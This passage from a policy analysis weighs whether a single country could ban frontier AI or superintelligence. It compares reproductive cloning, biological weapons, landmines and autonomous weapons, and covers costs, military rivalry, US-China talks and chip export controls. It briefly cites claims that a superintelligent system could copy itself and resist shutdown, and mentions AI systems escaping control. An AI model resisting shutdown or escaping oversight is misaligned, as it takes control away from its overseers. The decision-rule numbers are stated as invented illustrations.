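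In 2016, a New York doctor named John Zhang announced the birth of a boy to a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. According to *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, one of the scientists involved said that the team had chosen Mexico because it lacked rules. But the legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued that the team had broken Mexico's regulations on health research.

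A later correction to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) quotes Zhang's team as saying that it altered the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara for transfer. An ethics board in Mexico had approved the method, but none in the United States had, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022). The Food and Drug Administration told Zhang in August 2017 to stop marketing the procedure. By moving only the transfer to Mexico, the clinic had avoided the American restriction until after the child was born.

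An AI company could divide its work in the same way, with researchers in one country and a training run in another. A law that bans only training at home would not cover this. A stronger law could also punish residents who direct or pay for training abroad, but investigators would need evidence from a data centre in a country whose government might not want to help.

### Whether permission can spread

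BioEdge's *Mitochondrial donation* (2025) notes that Australia legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2022, seven years after Britain. There is some reason to think the policy spread from Britain. An Australian Senate committee looked at the British scheme in 2018, and Mary Herbert, who leads a clinical trial in Melbourne, previously worked on the technique in Newcastle, where Britain's only licensed clinic is. That clinic had reported eight births by July 2025.

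Clinics in other countries offered mitochondrial replacement without waiting for a law. A team working in Greece used it to treat infertility, and seven children were born. Callaway (2025) reported in *Scientific American* that tests found two of them still carried mitochondria from their mothers. Clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine now advertise the procedure as a way to rejuvenate older women's eggs, according to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400.

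The evidence that it helps such women is weak. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), describes a 2023 study in which six of 25 participants gave birth and a 2019 study in which one of 30 did. Neither had a control group. Herbert called it fundamentally wrong to sell an expensive treatment without supporting data. Macintosh (2026) interprets recent studies more favourably in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* and argues that American legal barriers harm patients and children.

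Far more women have trouble conceiving at 40 than carry a serious mitochondrial disease, so clinics had a reason to sell the treatment before anyone had shown that it worked. They could sell it in any country that had not banned it, even without a law expressly allowing it. Similarly, if a leading country banned frontier AI development and others did nothing, developers could move abroad and continue their work.

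### A simple decision rule

A simple rule helps to show why economic competition barely affected the cloning bans and could matter so much for AI. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A country adopts a ban if

a + q·b > c

Here *a* is the harm that the country's own ban averts even if nobody copies it, and *b* is the further harm averted if its rivals follow. *q* is the chance that the ban makes them follow, and *c* is the income the country gives up.

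For reproductive cloning, suppose that *a* is 5, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, in any unit of value. Most of the harm a government wants to prevent would happen to women and children in its own clinics, so its own law prevents most of it. The country loses almost nothing by acting. Even if *q* is zero, 5 is greater than 0.1, so the country bans cloning regardless of what others do.

For frontier AI, suppose a leading country expects total harm of 200. If it stops alone, rivals will probably build the same systems a little later, so its own ban averts only 10 of that harm. Averting the other 190 depends on rivals, and the forgone income is 100. At a *q* of 20 per cent, the left side of the rule is 10 + 38 = 48, which is less than the forgone income, so the country doesn't act. At 60 per cent, the left side rises to 10 + 114 = 124, which is enough for it to act. The threshold is (100 − 10) / 190,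 or about 47 per cent. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about whether rivals will follow.

The result changes if the country believes the technology would destroy whoever builds it:

| Belief | a | b | c | Smallest q that justifies a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning mainly harms people where it happens | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | None needed |
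| AI causes serious harm, and rivals would build it anyway | 10 | 190 | 100 | About 47% |
| AI destroys only the country that builds it | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | None needed |
| AI destroys everyone, whoever builds it | 100 | 1,900 | 100 | Anything above zero |

In the third row the country should stop at once, whatever its rivals do. The forgone income would be worth even less than the figure in the table, because a destroyed country could not spend it. Most people who want to ban superintelligence hold the belief in the fourth row. Under that belief, stopping alone protects a country only if nobody else goes ahead, which has a 5 per cent chance in the table. If rivals were certain to continue unless the ban persuaded them to stop, *a* would be zero and *q* would have to exceed 100 / 2,000, or 5 per cent. A government with this belief would therefore accept a low chance of being followed, but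 not a zero chance.

The rule is greatly simplified. It leaves out the security risk of falling behind a military rival. It also treats *q* as fixed, but when a leading country stops, its rivals have a chance to win its customers and so would lose more by following. Governments also rarely weigh a country's gains and losses as a single sum. Investors and employees who would lose money from an AI ban know this and can lobby against it, while the people it might save do not know that they would otherwise have been harmed.

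### What a ban on frontier AI would cost

Nvidia, an American company that designs many of the chips AI runs on, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double that of a year earlier. Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). American states provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007, a figure cited by Vakili and colleagues, which is about as much as Nvidia now takes in every five hours.

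Much AI investment relies on borrowing. The largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A sudden ban could therefore hurt lenders and pension funds that are not directly involved in AI development, so a finance ministry might oppose the ban even if it cared little about the technology.

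The effect on national income so far is more modest. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying rise in share prices. That is roughly $100 billion to $200 billion in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". An American ban that took effect now would probably cost the country less in its first year than one would expect from the sums invested. The larger loss would be the later growth that investors expect, which nobody can measure and which supporters and opponents of a ban will estimate very differently.

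Furman's figure is small partly because most of the money goes to imports. Some of the cost of an American ban would therefore fall on suppliers abroad, such as the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips and those in South Korea that make memory for them, so a country could lose a great deal even if it has no frontier developer.

The companies that would have to stop are concentrated in very few countries. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*. These totals are two years old and leave out government money, which matters more in China, but the order is unlikely to have changed. In the decision rule, Britain has a much smaller *c* than the United States. But a British ban would remove a weaker competitor, so it would avert less harm by itself and give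 other governments less reason to follow.

### How soon others could take over

If a leading country stopped developing frontier AI, customers could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

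On Raschka's figure, if the United States passed a ban in December 2026 and Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would match the best public American models by about March 2027. Supporters of the ban would gain only about three months' delay in reaching that level, which is why *a* is so small in the AI example. After that, foreign customers would have a growing reason to switch to Chinese models, and American companies would have no better model to win them back with.

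The true delay could be longer. Leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the gap to the best public model. Developers who are behind can also see which approaches worked for the leaders and train their own models on the leaders' answers, so they might slow down once they had nobody to follow. Even a company that matched the leaders' benchmark scores would need a huge number of chips, and the electricity to run them, to serve America's former customers.

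Unless the law said otherwise, companies could keep selling their existing models under a development ban, so their income would fall gradually as competitors improved. The first country to adopt a ban would therefore have a short period to persuade others while its losses were still fairly small. If it expected to lose its lead within months, however, its companies would press for repeal long before a treaty could be ready.

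### Valuable technologies that countries left unused

Large potential profits do not guarantee that somebody will pursue a technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, one of the group's researchers.

One case is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and reduce global warming. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Yet the countries that stand to gain most have not pursued it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Critics say nobody has shown it to be safe, but researchers cannot easily do so while even small tests meet resistance.

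Nuclear power is the second case. Countries began building reactors in the 1950s, but Italy later banned them, and AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety rules. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several on the basis of ordinary trials.

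In all three cases, disapproval held back an activity worth billions of dollars or more, whereas the cloning bans never had to stop anything that valuable. Regulators had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something useful. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked losing its standing in medicine altogether. Restricting a technology also slowed its improvement. American builders got less practice at making reactors cheaply, so nuclear power remained expensive and had fewer defenders.

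AI Impacts acknowledges an important weakness in its evidence, which is that much of the value in these cases would have gone to the public and no company could have collected it. A company could not have charged everyone who benefited from a cooler planet, and a vaccine maker that finished a month sooner might not have sold many more doses. AI companies, by contrast, charge their customers directly. In about 2023, AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. The taboo on geoengineering also began while the field was tiny, and it proved fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI research already employs far too many people for a few prominent scientists to keep others from pursuing it.

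Nuclear power is probably the best of the three comparisons, because it was already an established industry when governments restricted it. France did not follow Italy's example, though Italy's ban still spared Italians the risk of an accident at an Italian reactor. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts thinks possible, a country that gave up frontier AI would remain exposed to whatever its neighbours built.

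## Military rivalry

Reproductive cloning has no military use, so governments could ban it without having to persuade their defence ministries. They would have to persuade them to accept a ban on frontier AI, because armed forces already use AI to find targets, sift intelligence and break into computers. A government considering a halt to development would ask what its enemies would do while it stopped. Governments have faced that question over biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines and autonomous weapons.

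### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons before Nixon spoke, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. More than 180 states have joined. Nixon's decision probably helped, since American diplomats could hardly have pressed for a ban while their own army kept the weapons. But it was not the only cause, because Britain had already proposed a treaty and had closed its own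 offensive programme in the 1950s.

The Soviet government ratified the Biological Weapons Convention but, from about 1973, expanded its secret weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had destroyed their stocks and turned part of their main laboratory over to cancer research, but without inspections a suspicious rival could dismiss this as a show.

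In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the cause stayed in dispute until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. American commanders did not rely on them, because an infection takes days to disable an enemy and a change of wind can carry it to the wrong people. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Some advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

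Nixon was more cautious about giving up chemical weapons, which his commanders valued more than biological ones. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The country kept a large stockpile and accepted a complete ban only in a 1993 treaty that provided for inspections. A president who banned frontier AI unilaterally would be giving up something closer to the chemical weapons Nixon kept.

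### Anti-personnel landmines

The landmine ban began much as supporters of a national AI ban hope theirs will. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines, and campaigners pressed other governments to do the same. The usual forum for such questions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to tighten the rules on how armies use mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to bypass that forum and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

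In Ottawa in December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It came into force in March 1999, and by mid-2025 about 165 states had joined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas had not. American negotiators had wanted an exemption for mines in Korea and withdrew from the talks when other governments refused it.

The treaty still affected some countries that had not joined. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. Violations were also fairly easy to notice, because mines leave victims. Campaigners could document mine use in a yearly report, even though the treaty has no routine inspections.

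After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale, neighbouring countries with long borders to defend began to want the option of using anti-personnel mines too. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans them, and Finland announced two weeks later that it would also leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine declared it was suspending its obligations.

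A joint recommendation by four ministers is better evidence of governments influencing one another than anything in the cloning laws, but the decision that spread was to leave. Fear of Russia might have led each country to leave on its own, though Norway also borders Russia and said it would stay.

Most other governments still support the treaty, at least on paper. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 159 to 1 for a resolution promoting it, with Russia opposed and 19 countries abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). But the ban failed where armies most wanted the weapon, since the countries that left were among those with the most reason to expect a ground war.

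### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Such weapons are already in use and spreading, according to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The war in Ukraine has given armies a practical reason to want them. If the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is useless unless it can finish the attack by itself.

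UN votes make a ban on lethal autonomous weapons look popular. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). The full assembly passed another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The December 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

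The states that build the weapons voted differently. Russia opposed both the 2023 and 2025 resolutions, while China and Türkiye abstained on both. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025. The United States neither opposed nor abstained in 2023 but voted against in 2025. India opposed the 2023 resolution but not the 2025 one. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. Poland abstained in December 2025, while its withdrawal from the landmine treaty was pending.

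A vote in favour also committed a government to very little. The 2025 text asked states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called this a modest approach that fell short of what most countries wanted (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. A year later, 76 supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which was still fewer than half of the states that voted for the resolution.

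In September 2026, an expert group working under the conventional weapons treaty adopted its final report by consensus after three years of work, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). The treaty's 128 members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for AI weapons (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Russia held up the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal session.

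Because the forum works by consensus, any member could block the result. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Tariq Rauf, a former arms control official, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had also insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

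Rauf expects the treaty's strongest supporters to consider leaving the forum if it stays blocked. Governments did that for landmines, and again for cluster bombs in a process that began in Oslo and produced a treaty in 2008. An agreement of this kind could gain members quickly, but it would probably lack the countries that make most of the weapons.

### Usefulness and the chance of being caught

| | Biological weapons | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
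|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1972 | 1997 | None, with talks to continue until 2028 |
| Who joined | Nearly all states, including the major powers | About 160 states, without the United States, Russia, China or India | About 100 states want binding rules; several major producers do not |
| Military value | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Low for most armies, high on a threatened land border | High and rising |
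| Can outsiders see cheating? | Rarely | Use is visible, hidden stocks are not | Rarely, because the autonomy is in the software |
| Response to rivals and threats | The Soviet Union cheated even while relations with the West were improving | Five states left and Ukraine suspended its obligations | The United States moved to opposing the UN resolution |

Major powers joined weapons bans when they thought they could do without the weapon. Public disapproval mattered less. Landmines were deeply unpopular in 1997, but the governments that planned to use them still did not join the ban. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that wide membership does little to restrain members if nobody can check what they do.

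Armed forces want frontier AI and expect to want it more, which is also the main obstacle to banning autonomous weapons. But a ban on frontier AI may be easier to monitor than a ban on autonomous or biological weapons, because training a frontier model currently takes thousands of chips, which inspectors could look for. A drone with a human pilot can look identical to one without, and a biological weapons laboratory can resemble a vaccine plant.

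The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a more hopeful precedent. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. So rivals can give up a weapon they have stockpiled and planned to use, if each can check that the others are doing the same. But the Cold War had ended by the time they signed, and the major armies no longer expected to need chemical weapons.

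### Weapons that states chose not to build

These cases are all weapons that somebody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, identifies dozens of promising weapons that governments delayed, abandoned or never started. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

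Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments abandon weapons projects. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, while cancelled projects get little mention and may have left no record. Governments often considered these projects feasible at the time, although historians who find them may assume they could never have worked. A few governments gave them up because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

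The reasons these projects ended make the list less encouraging. Maas acknowledges that some governments apparently stopped because a technology seemed too expensive, unworkable or unnecessary, and that the exact motive can be hard to establish. A country with thousands of ordinary nuclear weapons had little reason to want one of 10 gigatons. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods opened for signature, although Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of that era.

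Maas also names conditions that helped governments abandon earlier technologies and that AI mostly lacks. Those technologies often needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, and a single institution controlled the project, so one decision could end it. AI companies earn money from every intermediate version, and several are working at once in more than one country. Maas concludes that the history should make people less pessimistic about restraint in AI, but that it doesn't provide a reliable plan for achieving it.

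### The argument against stopping alone

Opponents of a unilateral AI ban argue that it would let a rival take the lead. More capable models help armies and intelligence agencies, and a rival that keeps developing them will soon have better ones. Because AI also speeds up AI research, the rival's lead may grow. By the time the country that stopped sees its mistake, it may be too late to catch up.

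The best evidence for the first step comes from hacking. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. A country that stopped developing such models would lose a way to attack and a way to find holes in its own networks before an enemy's newer model does.

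The later steps are less certain. A development ban would let the armed forces keep using existing models, and drone guidance software does not need a frontier model. The United States would also keep its nuclear weapons, which made giving up biological weapons tolerable in 1969. Nuclear weapons would deter an invasion, but they would do little to deter hacking because countries do not threaten nuclear war over every theft of data.

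How quickly a country could restart also matters. Finland can buy or manufacture mines again within a few years. After a long AI ban, the best researchers might have left for other countries or other work. Nixon reduced a similar risk by keeping defensive research, and an AI law could let a government keep experts and chips. Rivals would then have reason to suspect that it was secretly continuing development, as Alibek's colleagues suspected the Americans were doing.

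### ControlAI's reply

ControlAI accepts part of this argument. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which sets out the group's position, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the chips, methods and weaker systems needed to build it. They favour a unilateral ban on superintelligence because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as any other. But they call a ban on new American data centres "unilateral disarmament" because the precursors are useful in war, science and business.

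Leahy and Alfour also think a data centre ban would fail to achieve its aim. Companies could build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, or get more out of the computers they already have. By one estimate they cite, training a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73, a fall of nearly 600-fold. They would limit precursors through international agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that nobody has to take a "leap of faith".

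The distinction answers the military objection if a law can distinguish superintelligence from slightly less capable systems. A country would then give up only a weapon that would act against its owner, and its armed forces could still use all other AI. But the most capable system the law permits might be the most valuable military technology in the world, so a rival government would have strong reason to develop AI right up to the legal limit and dispute where that limit is.

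ControlAI's own British draft also restricts more than the distinction suggests. Its rules on hacking skills and on automating AI research would limit precursors in Britain before any other country had agreed to do the same, and hacking is the skill intelligence agencies most want. This might do little harm to British security, because British companies are not leading AI development. But an American law on the same model, or the immediate pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, would come much closer to what Leahy and Alfour call disarmament.

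Miotti, who founded ControlAI, answers pessimists by pointing out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, so none had to disarm while facing rivals. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would ask the leading countries to stop developing it along with everyone else.

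### Whether any state gains from AI it cannot control

Miotti and Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, both argue that no state has an interest in building a system that nobody can control, which is hard to dispute when stated that way. Browne adds in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could copy itself, improve itself and resist being switched off. If every government accepted these arguments, each would stop for its own sake and a ban would need little enforcement.

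Rival governments may agree that an uncontrollable superintelligence is worthless but disagree about whether a particular system would be uncontrollable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling a superintelligence would bring a country a gain of 100 and losing control of it would bring a loss of 900. Building it is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent should not build, but a rival that puts it at 5 per cent expects an average gain of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 and carries on building.

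If the first government is sure the rival will build the system, it faces a 50 per cent chance of disaster whether or not it builds one too. If it stops and the system turns out to be controllable, the rival could also dominate it. Fear of disaster is therefore a reason to stop only if joining the race would make an accident more likely, or if stopping might persuade the rival to stop too. A race probably would make accidents more likely, because each side would have less time to test. But a government might still prefer to be first, particularly if it trusted its own engineers more than the rival's.

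Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the risk, found it extremely small and went ahead. No such calculation exists for superintelligence. Browne takes its absence as a reason to stop, while a more optimistic government could take it as a sign that the danger is speculative. Evidence trusted by both sides would do more to help them agree than another statement that losing control would be bad.

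A state can still build something dangerous to itself if it believes it can manage the danger. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union prepared large quantities of smallpox for use against distant cities, even though the disease spreads from person to person and across borders. Soviet planners presumably thought that distance and vaccination would protect their own people.

Governments that agree humans should control nuclear weapons may still refuse to be bound to that principle. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the assembly's first attempt to address the risk of AI in these systems, and notes warnings that false or corrupted data could lead to a mistaken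 launch. Britain, France and the United States had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, but all three voted against the resolution, as did Russia.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

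Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Two years earlier, the White House had announced in writing a narrower agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

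A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not stop either country from building more capable models, and neither president is known to have proposed a limit on development. The incident channel may be more useful to supporters of a ban. If each government told the other when its own systems had escaped control, their estimates of the danger might converge. But each would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main military rival, which the Soviet Union refused to do after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

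## Pressure from powerful states: chips, export controls and market access

No government appears to have punished or rewarded another over a law on reproductive cloning. The European Union came closest, because it required new members to adopt existing EU law. The Eastern European countries that joined in 2004 or later therefore had to accept a 1998 directive that denies patents on human cloning and a 2001 directive that forbids gene therapy trials that make heritable changes to a patient's germline. Neither directive required them to make cloning a crime.

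Governments could also have used research funding to press for cloning bans. The EU's research programmes do not fund reproductive cloning or heritable editing, but a country can accept their grants for other work without banning either. The New Atlantis proposed withholding American health research money from states that had not banned all human cloning, but the proposal never became law.

Powerful states had little reason to go further, because a cloned baby born abroad would not have endangered them. They also had nothing essential to withhold, since most countries have the eggs, microscopes and skilled staff that a cloning laboratory needs. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and companies in a handful of countries control their production.

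### Who makes AI chips

Engineers use specialised software to design an AI chip, and a factory prints the design onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never shipped one to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that one class of machine is no help if another essential class is missing.

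The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. Three companies make this memory, and the largest has about 57 per cent of the market. Another factory then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90 per cent of this packaging. Both percentages come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

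| Step | Main companies in 2026 | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, and Google and Amazon for their own use | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Printing advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
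| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Large data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States |

No country controls the whole chip supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign machines. Still, U.S. controls extend furthest, because the United States claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology. It can therefore forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying them to a Chinese customer, even if the chips never enter the United States.

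### The data centre moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill that would use this reach to influence foreign laws. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, spreading the economic gains to workers, and protecting consumers and the environment from new data centres.

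Section 4 would forbid the export of chips and servers for AI data centres, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The ban would start on the day of enactment, with no grace period or exemption for allies. The bill does not specify how officials should judge whether a law is comparable.

Read strictly, the clause would cut off almost every country at once. The United States would not yet have the required laws, since the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass them. China would meet one condition better than many American allies, because companies there must pass a security assessment before they offer an AI service to the public. Few countries, if any, also require new data centres to create union jobs and receive no subsidies, as the bill does.

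A country could satisfy the clause and keep building frontier AI, because the required laws regulate AI without banning its development. A government that wanted to spread a ban could use the same mechanism with a different condition, refusing chips to any country that lets companies build superintelligence.

Countries with little AI industry could accept that condition without losing much. France, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would face a harder choice, because they have their own AI developers and buy American chips. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could also retaliate by withholding chipmaking machines, memory chips or manufacturing capacity. China would lose little beyond what the United States already denies it.

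The decision rule used earlier for economic competition can include this pressure. A country adopts the ban if

a + q·b + p > c

Here *p*, the country's loss from refusing the ban, is the value of American chips to a country that obeys it minus the value of the best substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country expects no safety benefit from the ban, so *a* and *b* are zero, and that it would lose 3 by closing its one frontier developer. American chips are worth 10 to its hospitals, banks and other users, and Chinese substitutes are worth 2. Then *p* is 8 and the country adopts the ban. If the value of the substitutes rises to 8, *p* falls to 2 and the country refuses.

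This kind of pressure works poorly on a country that wants chips mainly to train frontier models. A country that obeyed the ban could not use the chips for that purpose, so *p* would be small even if no substitute existed.

The United States would also hurt itself, because Nvidia would lose many of its American and foreign customers at once if data center construction were halted at home and chip exports were blocked. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

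### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of what withholding them can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, but smuggling on the reported scale would not close the gap.

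Huawei makes China's main substitute for American chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production, and Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made memory. A country that lost access to American chips could not expect Huawei to replace them soon, because Chinese customers already want more computing power than they can get.

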